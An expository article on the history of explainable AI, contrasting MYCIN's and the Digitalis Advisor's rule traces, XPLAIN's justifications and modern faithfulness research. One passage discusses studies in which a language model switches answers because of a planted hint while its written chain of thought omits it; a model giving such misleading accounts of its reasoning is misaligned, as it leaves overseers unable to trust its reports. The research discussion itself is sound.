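# Unfaithful explanations in expert-system rule traces and modern post-hoc attribution methods

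## Two ways an explanation of a machine's decision can fail

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to make computer programs' decisions understandable to the people who use the programs or answer for them. It dates back to the medical advice programs of the early 1970s. In 1973 a Stanford group published its first journal article on MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. The article already included samples of MYCIN's printed explanations, as the group recalls in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. These early programs applied rules that people had written. Many of the systems that people now want explained learned their behaviour from data instead, so researchers have had to find other ways of explaining them.

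Builders of expert systems found that their rule traces correctly listed which rules had run but didn't explain why those rules were sound. Critics of post-hoc attribution methods object that an explanation may be wrong about what produced the output. This difference comes largely from how each kind of program reaches an answer.

### Written rules and learned weights

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge that people have written down, usually as rules. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the MYCIN group's book on the project, says such a program should give expert-level advice, be understandable, and let its builders add new knowledge easily. The program's two main parts are a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules about the subject, and a general-purpose inference engine, which applies them to a case.

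A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion." *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints several of MYCIN's rules in English. Under Rule 009, if an organism's laboratory stain is gram-negative and the organism is a coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The phrase stands for 0.8 on a scale from -1 to 1, a number the MYCIN group called a certainty factor.

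MYCIN mostly applied its rules by backward chaining, which starts from the question and works towards the data. Suppose the goal is to determine whether C is true. The program looks for rules that conclude C and finds "if B, then C". B has not been established, so it becomes a new goal, and the program finds "if A, then B". No rule concludes A, so the program prompts the user for A.

Scott and colleagues show the same thing happening in a consultation. MYCIN was trying to identify an organism. Rule 009 failed, and Rule 003 could help only once the organism's category (roughly, its family of bacteria) was established, so finding the category became a goal. Rule 037 can be used to infer the category, and one of its conditions is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. MYCIN had no rule for establishing that, so it asked the doctor. If the condition holds and the organism is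 also gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, Rule 037 concludes with a certainty factor of 0.8 that the category is Enterobacteriaceae. MYCIN can then apply Rule 003 to help identify the organism.

MYCIN searched more broadly than the A-B-C scheme suggests. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes how, if a rule required the infection to be meningitis, MYCIN set the general goal of identifying the infection and tried every rule relevant to that goal. Still, each link in the chain was a statement that a medical expert had supplied, and a programmer could produce an explanation by printing the links.

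A learned model has nothing like this to print. Its designers fix the form of a calculation, typically a very long series of multiplications and additions, but not the multipliers, which are called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The model's output for a new case therefore depends on numbers that nobody wrote. A person can read a model with five weights, but large language models have billions. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) borrows Boge's distinction between two sources of the resulting opacity. The first is the training process, with its complicated data preparation and settings, and better practice can often reduce the opacity it causes. The second is the way networks hold knowledge in their weights and in the intermediate numbers they compute for each input. Herrera regards the opacity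 from this source as irreducible.

An exact record of every step a neural network takes would consist of billions of arithmetical operations with no medical, legal or linguistic meaning attached. A post-hoc explanation shortens and translates this computation for human readers. It is produced for a finished model or output by a method that took no part in the decision. A common form highlights the words of a text that mattered most to the model's output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that such highlighting methods apply broadly because they don't require retraining or changing the model. Sun also describes explanations of language models as simplified and possibly imprecise approximations of what goes on inside. Shortening makes the explanation readable but can also introduce errors.

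### What "why?" can ask

Scott and colleagues knew in 1977 that a user's "why?" could have several interpretations. To avoid elaborate language processing, they had MYCIN restate the question in longer form before answering it. In seminars held in 1979 and 1980, the MYCIN group reviewed cases where the program had answered users poorly, and found simple questions that could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. MYCIN could handle only one reading of "why?", which Clancey paraphrases as "How is this information useful?"

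At least four readings matter, and a single recommendation can illustrate them all. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) discusses a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. One fragment of the program set a reduction factor to 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously; otherwise it set the factor to 1.00. Suppose a patient's calcium level is 11, the program recommends a lower dose, and the doctor asks why.

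The doctor may want to know which steps the program ran. It compared 11 with 10, set the factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons for reduction. Swartout's program could print all these steps, including the bookkeeping, but he thought the bookkeeping was more likely to confuse a physician than to help.

The doctor may instead want to know what in the input made the difference. In this case it was the calcium reading. Had it been 9, with no intravenous calcium, the factor would have been 1.00. This question implies a comparison between the dose the patient got and the one the doctor expected. The answer can be read directly from the steps of a two-line fragment, but not from a model with thousands of inputs and billions of weights. Much of the modern work on explanation is an attempt to estimate it.

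Why the advice is right is a separate question. High calcium makes parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker more likely to take over the beat. Digitalis does the same, and several pacemakers running at once can set off a dangerous arrhythmia. The program did not contain these facts or need them to run, so it could not print them. An answer of this type is a justification, an argument that the rule or the conclusion is correct. It would be just as good if the program had arrived at the lower dose by accident.

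Finally, the explanation that satisfies one person may not satisfy another. A cardiologist may need only the word "calcium", while a student may need the physiology. In Swartout's informal trials of 1979, medical students and fellows asked questions aloud while running the program. They wanted to know its methods and the justifications for them, and some questions showed puzzlement over what it meant by "stable" kidney function. Swartout did not formally analyze the transcripts, so they show that such questions arise but not how often. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists acceptance and persuasion as reasons for wanting explanations, along with understanding, debugging and education. Satisfying the user is therefore a legitimate aim, but it is also the easiest to meet in the wrong way. Southwick warned in his 1991 review of the field, *Explaining reasoning*, that some explanations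 may leave a user happy with a conclusion without supplying what the user would need to refute it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Research on learned models has settled on the terms "faithfulness" and "plausibility". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Questions about the machine's steps or the decisive input call for a faithful answer, but an answer that is only plausible can still satisfy the listener.

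In an invented example, a hospital trains a model on old records to predict which patients with a chest infection will need intensive care. Night staff used to draw blood mainly from patients who already worried them, so the hour of the blood test became a good predictor. For one patient, changing the time of the test from 3 a.m. to 3 p.m. flips the prediction, while changing the temperature or the oxygen level has no effect. Any doctor would accept the explanation "high temperature, low blood oxygen", but it is false as an account of the model. If the explanation were "blood drawn at 3 a.m.", the doctor would suspect a software fault, even though it correctly identifies what made the difference. This second explanation is also more useful, because staff can tell from it that the model will go wrong if the hospital moves its routine blood tests to the night.

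The convincing explanation in this case is medically reasonable. The patient does have a fever and low oxygen, and both are signs of severe illness. Herrera uses a separate term, truthfulness, for agreement with facts outside the model, and an explanation can be truthful in that sense and still unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A developer can add a component that generates a one-sentence explanation for each output and train it on explanations written by people. The component then learns to produce explanations that people find good, but nothing in the training ties them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think such explanations are most dangerous when someone relies on them as reports of the model's reasoning, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind. For example, a judge might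 see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

People also cannot tell the two apart by looking. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not have needed the explanation, so people's ratings measure plausibility instead. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to intervene on the model or its input, as in the example above of changing the hour on the form. The same scepticism applies to models that their designers call interpretable by construction. Several researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word counts in the next step of some networks, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that reading.

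The definition is imprecise, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, because there is no standard account of what a model's "reasoning process" is or how to compare two of them. They add that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model does. A critic who looks for a counterexample will generally find one. They conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, and that the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

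### Leaving out and misstating

An explanation can fail to be fully faithful by leaving something out or by misstating something. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) use two terms from logic to describe how faithful an explanation is. An explanation is complete to the extent that it gives "the whole truth" about the system, and sound to the extent that it gives "nothing but the truth". An explanation is therefore less complete if it describes only some of the factors a program used, and less sound if it describes a simpler procedure than the one that ran.

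Swartout describes both faults in the older programs, and each comes from a different way of producing explanations. Some programmers wrote explanations in advance and stored them beside the code, such as a message that the patient is too young for the program to treat. If a colleague later changes the code but forgets the message, the program prints something false. Other programmers generated the text from the code itself. Such an explanation cannot disagree with the program, but it omits anything the code lacks, such as the reason why calcium matters. MYCIN's printed rules are of this second type, which is why complaints about them concern omission.

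Kulesza and colleagues tried to find out which fault harms users more. They built a music recommender and gave 17 people up to eight songs each, with explanations at one of four settings of soundness and completeness. People who received the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the top four scores for understanding the system, and completeness seemed to help understanding more than soundness did. When soundness was very low, participants found that the explanations took more effort, and they lost trust in them. With 17 people across four conditions, these results are suggestive at most. They also come from a recommender whose workings the researchers knew, so the researchers could decide exactly how much to leave out or falsify.

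Soundness and completeness can be checked exactly when a system consists of explicit statements. *Why Not?* (2026) describes such a check for mission-planning software, which searches for a plan that satisfies a list of written constraints. If a user asks why the plan excludes an option, the explanation is a set of constraints that rule it out. Soundness requires that every cited constraint is in the model and has the status claimed for it. Completeness requires that the cited constraints are together enough to rule out the option. Minimality, a further condition, requires that dropping any one of them would make the option possible again, so that none is unnecessary. A rule-based expert system could meet much the same tests. A neural network has no list of constraints or rules to check an explanation against, so false statements about it are easier to make and harder to detect.

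The two faults are sometimes hard to tell apart. Suppose the hospital's model did give a little weight to temperature and much more to the hour of the blood test, but the explanation lists only temperature. The explanation is true, but a doctor who assumes it lists the most important factors will wrongly conclude that temperature mattered most.

Current arguments about chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, concern cases like this. In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer and its written steps never mention the hint, researchers count the steps as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Computation in these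 models is spread over many parts at once, and no linear text could list every influence on it. They argue only that leaving out the hint does not prove the steps unfaithful, not that chains of thought are faithful in general.

Their objection is strong against anyone who demands a full list of influences. It is weaker against a reader who asked what made the difference, because the test selects only cases where the hint changed the answer. An explanation that omits the hint doesn't answer that reader's question, and giving other reasons instead is misleading even if each of those reasons played some part.

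## Rule traces: an accurate record that leaves out the reasons

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Every question the early program asked came from a rule it was testing, so a programmer puzzled by a question needed to see that rule. Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's builders, added a command called RULE that displayed the rule in LISP, MYCIN's programming language. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group realized at its weekly meetings that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor. When the 1973 article appeared, RULE displayed the current rule in English, and MYCIN offered no other explanation.

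Gorry, who had worked at M.I.T. on a program for diagnosing kidney failure, further influenced the group with an essay published at about the same time. He wanted programs to identify the steps and facts behind a deduction so that an expert could correct them. MYCIN's later commands did this well.

### From rules to English sentences

*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes how the translation works. Each item that can appear in a rule has a short phrase with gaps. The phrase for fever is "* is febrile", and the program replaces the asterisk with the patient. Most other facts follow the pattern "the [property] of [object] is [value]", which gives clauses such as "the morphology of the organism is coccus". The wording of a conclusion depends on its certainty factor. Evidence is "strongly suggestive" from 0.8 upwards, "suggestive" from 0.4 and "weakly suggestive" below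 that.

According to Scott and colleagues, MYCIN's rules all draw on a library of about 60 basic functions, so nobody had to write a separate explanation for a new rule made from those functions. This mattered because the rule base grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978.

The English in a rule trace is only as accurate as the phrases people wrote for it, and some of its words have technical meanings that a doctor could miss. MYCIN treats an organism's identity as "known" only if the best-supported candidate has a certainty factor above 0.2. It could therefore print that the identity is not known when it has weak evidence for one.

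### WHY, HOW and the history tree

RULE covered only the rule being tested. Randall Davis, who joined the project during the next two years, turned it into WHY, which a user could repeat to move from one rule to the next. He also added HOW, for moving in the other direction. Both commands relied on a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each node stood for a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism, and listed any question the program asked to reach that goal, the rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which clause failed. The program recorded each further goal beneath the rule that needed it.

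In response to WHY, the program moves up the tree and prints the goal above the current question and the rule that connects the two, separating the conditions it has already established from those still open. In response to HOW, it moves down from a fact to its sources. In the consultation about Enterobacteriaceae described earlier, the user asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could live with or without oxygen. MYCIN cited Rule 027, which had supported that answer at 0.8 and the alternative, an organism that cannot grow in oxygen, at 0.2. When the user asked the same about the gram stain, MYCIN replied that the user had supplied it in answer to question 11.

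Users could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a conclusion, so a doctor could check a rejected diagnosis as well as an accepted one. One user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus. The program searched for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, found only Rule 033, and reported that the rule's second condition, that the organism was round, was already false.

MYCIN's explanation routines could read the rules but not the interpreter, the part of the program that applies them, so programmers wrote facts about the interpreter into each routine by hand. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating a routine, its explanations could have become false. Swartout found the same fault in messages stored beside the code.

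### Question 23

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) includes part of a consultation about J. Smith, a patient with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Question 23 was whether Smith was a compromised host (someone with weakened defences against infection). The doctor typed WHY three times before answering.

MYCIN first replied that the answer would help determine whether Smith was immunosuppressed. Under Rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely (1.0) not immunosuppressed. When the doctor asked why that mattered, MYCIN printed Rule 395. Under that rule, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. The last WHY led to Rule 543. MYCIN had already established three of this rule's conditions: the infection was meningitis, it was bacterial, and the evidence about its cause was only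 circumstantial. If Smith was also receiving corticosteroids, the rule would give evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The doctor then answered no. Rules 343 and 395 applied in turn, MYCIN concluded that Smith had not received corticosteroids, and Rule 543 failed. After the consultation, the user asked whether MYCIN had considered steroids. It answered that Rule 543 could have used that fact, but the relevant clause was already known to be false. When the user asked how this was known, MYCIN cited Rule 395 and question 23.

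All of this is a correct report of what the program did. MYCIN never asked about steroids, but inferred their absence with complete certainty from a "no" to a much broader question. A doctor who knew that Smith was taking steroids, but had not considered that this made him a compromised host, could find the mistake from these replies and correct the answer to question 23.

The same replies contain no reason to connect steroids with *E. coli*. Clancey's reason is that steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. The replies also print all three rules in the same "if" and "then" form, which doesn't distinguish the kinds of work they do. Rule 543 goes from a risk factor to its likely consequences. Rules 343 and 395 eliminate a specific possibility because a more general one is absent, so the program doesn't have to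 ask about each in turn.

### What a rule omits

Clancey came to these problems through GUIDON, a program he had built to tutor medical students using MYCIN's rules. He expected MYCIN's explanation commands to provide much of the teaching, but they helped students surprisingly little. His analysis begins with a rule about an antibiotic: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline.

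The reason is that tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule includes neither the chemistry nor the social consequences of black teeth. MYCIN can apply the rule without them, but a doctor may need them to know when to break it. If a child has an infection that could be fatal, and tetracycline is the drug that would treat it, discoloured teeth may be an acceptable harm, but someone who has only the rule cannot make that judgement.

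MYCIN's trace of a tetracycline decision doesn't mention bones and teeth because the program never reasoned about them. The trace can therefore be a full account of what ran and still leave out the reasons the decision is sensible. Clancey doubts that even the experts usually reasoned through those intermediate steps. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reciting steps they had consciously taken. The steps are the same for almost every patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them.

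Rules also differ in the kind of reason that supports them. Clancey found four kinds in MYCIN:

- An identifying property supports the rule that a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism that cannot grow in oxygen may be *Bacteroides*.
- A causal process supports the tetracycline rule.
- Common knowledge supports the rule that a male patient is not pregnant.
- A definition supports the rule that a drug given by mouth and poorly absorbed was not given adequately, because "adequately" means that enough of it reached the body.

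Clancey thinks that naming the type of reason is enough explanation for three of these. Causal rules need more, but MYCIN's rule language had no way to mark which rules were causal. It also didn't record how the concepts within a rule were related. For example, the knowledge base never explicitly stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The group did provide a place to record reasons. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* describes optional slots for a rule's author, references to the medical literature, and a written justification for certain complicated rules whose English translation was hard to follow. The program did not use these notes for human readers to draw conclusions, so a missing or mistaken note would not have affected a consultation.

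### Clauses that are not evidence

Some of what a printed rule contains can mislead. Rule 535, which Clancey calls the alcoholic rule, has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is older than 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. It concludes that there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

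The age condition keeps the program from asking about a child's drinking, because the rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics. A student could easily mistake the condition for medical evidence and conclude that these bacteria are more common in adults. Clancey calls such a condition a screening clause. Another rule requires that a complete blood count is available before it uses the white cell count, because the white cell count is part of the complete count.

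The first three conditions of Rule 535 set the context in which the rule applies, and aren't symptoms or risk factors either. That leaves only alcoholism, which matters because it weakens the patient's defences and lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. Clancey wrote a small program that removed screening and context clauses from MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis, and reports that a single clause remained in the vast majority of MYCIN's rules. A trace of Rule 535 correctly lists all five conditions the interpreter checked, but doesn't show which one is the evidence.

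### Order with a plan behind it, and order without one

The order of clauses in a MYCIN rule determined what the program did next, even though "A and B" is logically the same as "B and A". MYCIN had to determine whether the infection was meningitis before considering whether the meningitis was bacterial, because Rule 535 and similar rules list the conditions in that order. MYCIN's top rule, Rule 092, has the program consider the organisms grown in the laboratory, then other organisms suggested by circumstantial evidence, and then the treatment. Clancey describes this as more a procedure than a logical statement.

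Clancey traced how these rules called on one another and worked out the order in which MYCIN settled its main questions. It first established whether there was an infection, then what type it was, then which cultures were contaminated and which showed significant growth, and then which organism was present. Later it determined whether the meningitis was bacterial and which specific bacteria the treatment should cover. This is a recognizable medical strategy of starting with broad categories and narrowing them. MYCIN followed it in every consultation, but the program contained no statement of the strategy that it could print.

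Shortliffe explains that rule writers generally began each rule with the conditions that appeared in the most rules, so that the program could reject a rule early and save effort. A reader of the printed rule could not tell whether a condition came first for medical reasons or for efficiency.

The order of the rules themselves is more seriously misleading. When several rules could help with a goal, MYCIN tried them in numeric order, the order in which its builders had entered them. In his earlier technical report on the same analysis, Clancey calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". Because trying a rule could lead to a question, the numbering often determined what MYCIN asked the doctor next.

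Clancey prints questions 31 to 39 of another consultation. MYCIN asked whether the patient had ever had surgery, and then about neurosurgery, a crowded home, recent alcohol abuse, infection caught in hospital, inflammation of the epiglottis, ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. The step from surgery to neurosurgery makes sense, because a patient who has never had surgery can't have had neurosurgery. Nothing medical connects the crowded home to the alcohol question that followed it, but the two steps look the same on the screen.

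A human consultant's questions usually follow a line of thought, so a doctor will tend to read one into the program's questions too. When MYCIN asks about alcohol before steroids, it does so because Rule 535 has a lower number than Rule 543. A student might instead infer that alcoholism is the likelier cause of this infection, or that the program has begun to suspect *Diplococcus*. Typing WHY would not correct the student. MYCIN would print Rule 535, which correctly explains what the answer is for, but the student would probably take this as the reason for asking now. The student would then have a false belief about the program even though every printed statement was true.

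*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that doctors complained when the program did not ask questions in the order they were used to. They expected to discuss where, when and how a culture was taken as soon as someone mentioned it. The builders responded by making MYCIN ask a fixed list of basic questions first, even though this occasionally meant asking for something no rule would need. The complaints show that doctors expected a sensible order, but not how often they drew false medical conclusions from the order they got.

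The numbering made almost no difference to MYCIN's conclusions. The program tried every relevant rule rather than stopping at the first success, and Shortliffe states that the order did not affect its advice, with one small exception. Some rules had a condition about the same thing they concluded, and if several of these succeeded, their order could change the final certainty factor.

Davis later introduced meta-rules, which control the order in which other rules are tried. One meta-rule, for pelvic abscesses, gave a certainty factor of 0.4 to trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. This order has a medical basis, but Clancey points out that the rule again omits the principle behind it, which is to consider common causes first. He later wrote such principles down separately in a new program, NEOMYCIN.

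### Bookkeeping in the Digitalis Advisor

These difficulties also arose in programs that didn't use rules. The Digitalis Advisor, the heart-drug program that Swartout studied, consisted of ordinary procedures. It explained itself by translating its code and a record of what it had run. Swartout prints its account of a patient with myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency that makes digitalis more dangerous.

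The program reported that it had asked whether myxedema was present and that the answer was yes. It then listed adding myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removing it from the "degradable conditions", setting the factor of reduction due to myxedema to 0.67, and adding myxedema to the "reasons of reduction". It also printed the contents of each list after the change.

Three of these four steps are the bookkeeping that Swartout expected to confuse physicians, which the program needed to record why it had reduced the dose. Only the 0.67 affects the patient, and even there the printout has no plain statement that the dose is going down. MYCIN's rules at least resembled statements a doctor might make, but in the Digitalis Advisor's trace the one important step is hard to find among accurate reports of unimportant ones.

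As with calcium, the printout doesn't include the reason the condition calls for less digitalis. Swartout compares such a program to a cook who can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. His remedy was a system called XPLAIN, which recorded such reasons.

### Which rule made the difference

Even a reader who wants nothing more than the causes of a conclusion can have trouble finding them in a trace. MYCIN often had more than one rule supporting the same conclusion, and it combined their certainty factors. If the first rule contributes *x* and the second contributes *y*, both positive, the total is

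*x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

The second rule closes a fraction *y* of the gap that remains between *x* and complete certainty.

If two rules support *E. coli* with certainty factors of 0.8 and 0.3, and MYCIN is certain of all their conditions, the combined certainty factor is 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.86. Removing the weaker rule would lower it only to 0.80, while removing the stronger one would lower it to 0.30. The trace lists both in the same way, as rules that succeeded and supported the conclusion.

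MYCIN did print numbers beside the rules. In the examples that Scott and colleagues give, a HOW command during a consultation shows the certainty factor of each rule, so a reader who knew the formula could work out the rest. After a consultation, MYCIN instead showed the running total after each rule. For one organism, the total for *E. coli* went from 0.47 to 0.55 to 0.74. It is natural to read each rise as that rule's contribution, but the size of the rise depends on which rule ran first:

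| | Rule with 0.8 | Rule with 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the total if the rule is removed | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Rise in the running total if the rule runs first | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Rise in the running total if the rule runs second | 0.56 | 0.06 |

If the weaker rule has the lower number, it appears to contribute 0.30, five times the amount the final total would fall without it. The total is the same in either order, so the arbitrary numbering of the rules doesn't affect the diagnosis here, but it does mislead the reader about what the diagnosis depended on.

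Which rule mattered also depends on which result the doctor has in mind. MYCIN accepted a condition as true if its certainty factor was above 0.2, so either rule alone would have been enough for a later rule that required *E. coli*, and neither was necessary. But the stronger rule accounted for most of the organism's certainty factor, and the later rule's own conclusion would have been weaker with 0.30 than with 0.80.

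An experiment suggests that the final treatment was even less sensitive. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases in 1979 after rounding all the certainty factors in the rules to coarser scales. When they allowed only multiples of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could prescribe the same treatment even when its diagnosis changed. Ten cases from one area of medicine can't settle how such systems behave in general, but they show that a number in the trace could matter a good deal to the diagnosis without affecting the treatment.

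The certainty factors also bring the trace close to a false statement. MYCIN's translator described each one as a strength of evidence, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that most of them mixed probability with costs and benefits. One rule suggested treating burn patients for *Pseudomonas*. Other organisms also infect burns, but *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the rule writers gave it extra weight to make sure that MYCIN considered it. This is sound medical practice, but a doctor who reads the printed rule will take the number to mean that *Pseudomonas* is likely, when part of it reflects how disastrous it would be to miss the infection.

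### How far a trace is faithful

MYCIN's trace is highly faithful at the level of goals and rules. The explanation routines printed the same rules that the interpreter had applied, along with a record the program made as it ran. A sceptical user could test this account with the CHANGE command, which was meant for correcting mistakes, by giving a different answer to an earlier question and seeing whether the advice changed.

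The traces were faithful only for the parts of the program written as rules. MYCIN originally chose drugs with ordinary LISP code, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* notes that the program could not justify those choices as it justified its diagnoses. Clancey later rewrote that part so that it could explain its choices.

The individual LISP operations lie below the level of rules, and a doctor has no use for them. The reasons that Clancey and Swartout wanted lie above it, but adding them would not always make an explanation more faithful. MYCIN did move from broad categories of disease to narrower ones, so describing this strategy would have given the user a true fact about the program that the trace omitted. Mentioning bones and teeth would have added a true fact about tetracycline, but nothing about how MYCIN reached its decision. The program asked about alcohol before steroids only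 because somebody entered the alcohol rule first, so a medical reason for that order would be false, even though it would satisfy the doctor better.

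## Justifications: recording why a rule is right

The people who wrote the program knew the reasons for its rules, but a rule trace leaves them out. Swartout (1983) tried to keep these reasons in *XPLAIN* by having one program write another and record how it did so.

Swartout used XPLAIN to rewrite major parts of the Digitalis Advisor. XPLAIN's program writer starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into more specific goals, such as anticipating toxicity, until it reaches basic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Those operations make up the new Digitalis Advisor, which a doctor runs like the old one. When the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN's explanation routines read the tree of goals above those operations, which Swartout calls the refinement structure.

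### Facts and methods

The program writer draws on two bodies of knowledge that most expert systems mixed together in their rules. One is the domain model, which contains facts about the subject. For digitalis, it is a network of causes and effects. High calcium, low potassium and digitalis each increase automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over the beat. This may lead to ventricular fibrillation, an arrhythmia that the model marks as dangerous but contains no advice on preventing. Swartout compares these facts to what medical students learn in class in their first two years.

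The domain principles contain the methods, which students pick up later by watching experienced doctors. Under one principle, which covers drug toxicity in general, a patient should get less of a drug if something in the patient makes the drug's harmful effects worse. This principle has three main parts, with gaps that the program writer fills from the domain model.

| Part of the principle | General form | Filled in for calcium |
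|---|---|---|
| Goal | Anticipate the toxicity of a drug | Anticipate digitalis toxicity |
| Domain rationale | A finding causes a dangerous change that more of the drug also causes | High calcium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and so does more digitalis |
| Prototype method | If the finding exists, reduce the dose; otherwise maintain it | If calcium is high, reduce the dose of digitalis; otherwise maintain it |

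The general form doesn't mention the heart, so Swartout expected the principle to work for other drugs if someone supplied a new domain model.

### How the calcium check gets into the program

When the program writer reaches the goal of anticipating digitalis toxicity, it looks for a principle with a matching goal and finds this one. It then searches the domain model for every finding that fits the domain rationale, including high calcium and low potassium. It excludes the increase in digitalis itself, counts each finding only once even if it causes several dangerous changes, and requires that the finding's effect at least add to the drug's. For each remaining finding, it copies the prototype method, fills the gaps and places the copy in the refinement structure under the goal. The copy for calcium creates smaller goals, such as finding out whether calcium is high, which the program writer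 breaks down in turn.

The copies don't specify what to do for a patient with both high calcium and low potassium, who might need one reduction or two. The program writer treats this as another goal and applies a principle that puts the checks in sequence, so that each can lower the dose left by the one before. The principle applies only if neither finding causes the other, because otherwise the patient would get two reductions for one underlying problem. Having both findings must also be worse than having one. Finally, each reduction must multiply the dose by a number below 1, because repeated subtraction could make the dose negative.

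In a run Swartout prints, the patient's calcium is 13. The new program compares this with a threshold of 11, then multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. If the doctor types "why?" when the program asks for the calcium level, XPLAIN first gives the goal above the current step, which is anticipating digitalis toxicity. It then finds the principle that created the step and states the domain rationale in English, that high calcium also causes increased automaticity. Finally, it explains that the program reduces the dose if calcium is high. If the doctor has already asked about potassium, XPLAIN omits the causes it has described and points out the similarity. The old program answered the same question only by saying that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, as part of beginning therapy.

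XPLAIN can also hide the bookkeeping that cluttered the old traces. A developer can label a step in a prototype method as of interest only to programmers, and every copy of the step keeps the label. The explanation routines omit these steps for doctors and include them for someone maintaining the program.

The justification covers only part of the decision. Calcium's effect on the heart is a reason to lower the dose, but it doesn't justify multiplying the dose by 0.8 or doing so only when calcium is above 11. The causal links have no numerical weights, so XPLAIN prompts the developer for any numbers the program needs. The old Digitalis Advisor used a factor of 0.75 and a threshold of 10. The same causal argument fits both programs, but the old one would have reduced the dose for the patient described earlier, whose calcium was 11, and the new one would not.

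### An error that the old traces could not reveal

The conditions attached to the principles also exposed a medical error. The old Digitalis Advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid deficiency, as a sensitivity like high calcium, and its traces accurately reported the resulting dose reduction. When Swartout tried to derive the same step, he realized that myxedema would fail the condition that its effect add to those of the other findings. He went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema causes digitalis to accumulate because the kidneys remove it more slowly, but doesn't make the patient more sensitive to it. Myxedema therefore belonged in the part of the program that models excretion.

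A patient with myxedema may still need less digitalis, so the old advice may have been roughly right. But the designers had the wrong reason for it, and a trace without reasons could not show that. Swartout says he occasionally found flaws in the original program this way, though he describes only this one in detail.

His evidence that the new explanations are better consists of printed examples of the old and new ones. He reports no trial with doctors, and the new program still lacked the model of excretion and the routines for judging whether the treatment was working.

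### Explainable Expert Systems

Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems* describes how a group that included Swartout extended this approach into a general framework, EES. Its program writer also works from general goals to specific actions and keeps a record. The main addition is that when EES has no method for a goal, it can restate the goal in other terms, using definitions in the domain model. It records the restatement so that it can explain that too.

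The group's main example is the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests improvements to Lisp programs. One suggestion is to replace the command SETQ with SETF. Both store a value, but SETF works with more kinds of storage location. A conventional expert system could simply contain this replacement as a rule.

EES derives it instead. Suppose the user wants a program that is easier to maintain. The program writer has no method for applying "transformations that enhance maintainability", so it splits them into local ones, which it can check by looking at a single expression, and distributed ones, which involve several places in the program. It has no method for the local ones either, so it restates the goal using the domain model's definition, under which a transformation enhances maintainability if the new construct has a more general use than the old one. It then lists the transformations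 that fit, including SETQ to SETF, and finds methods for them.

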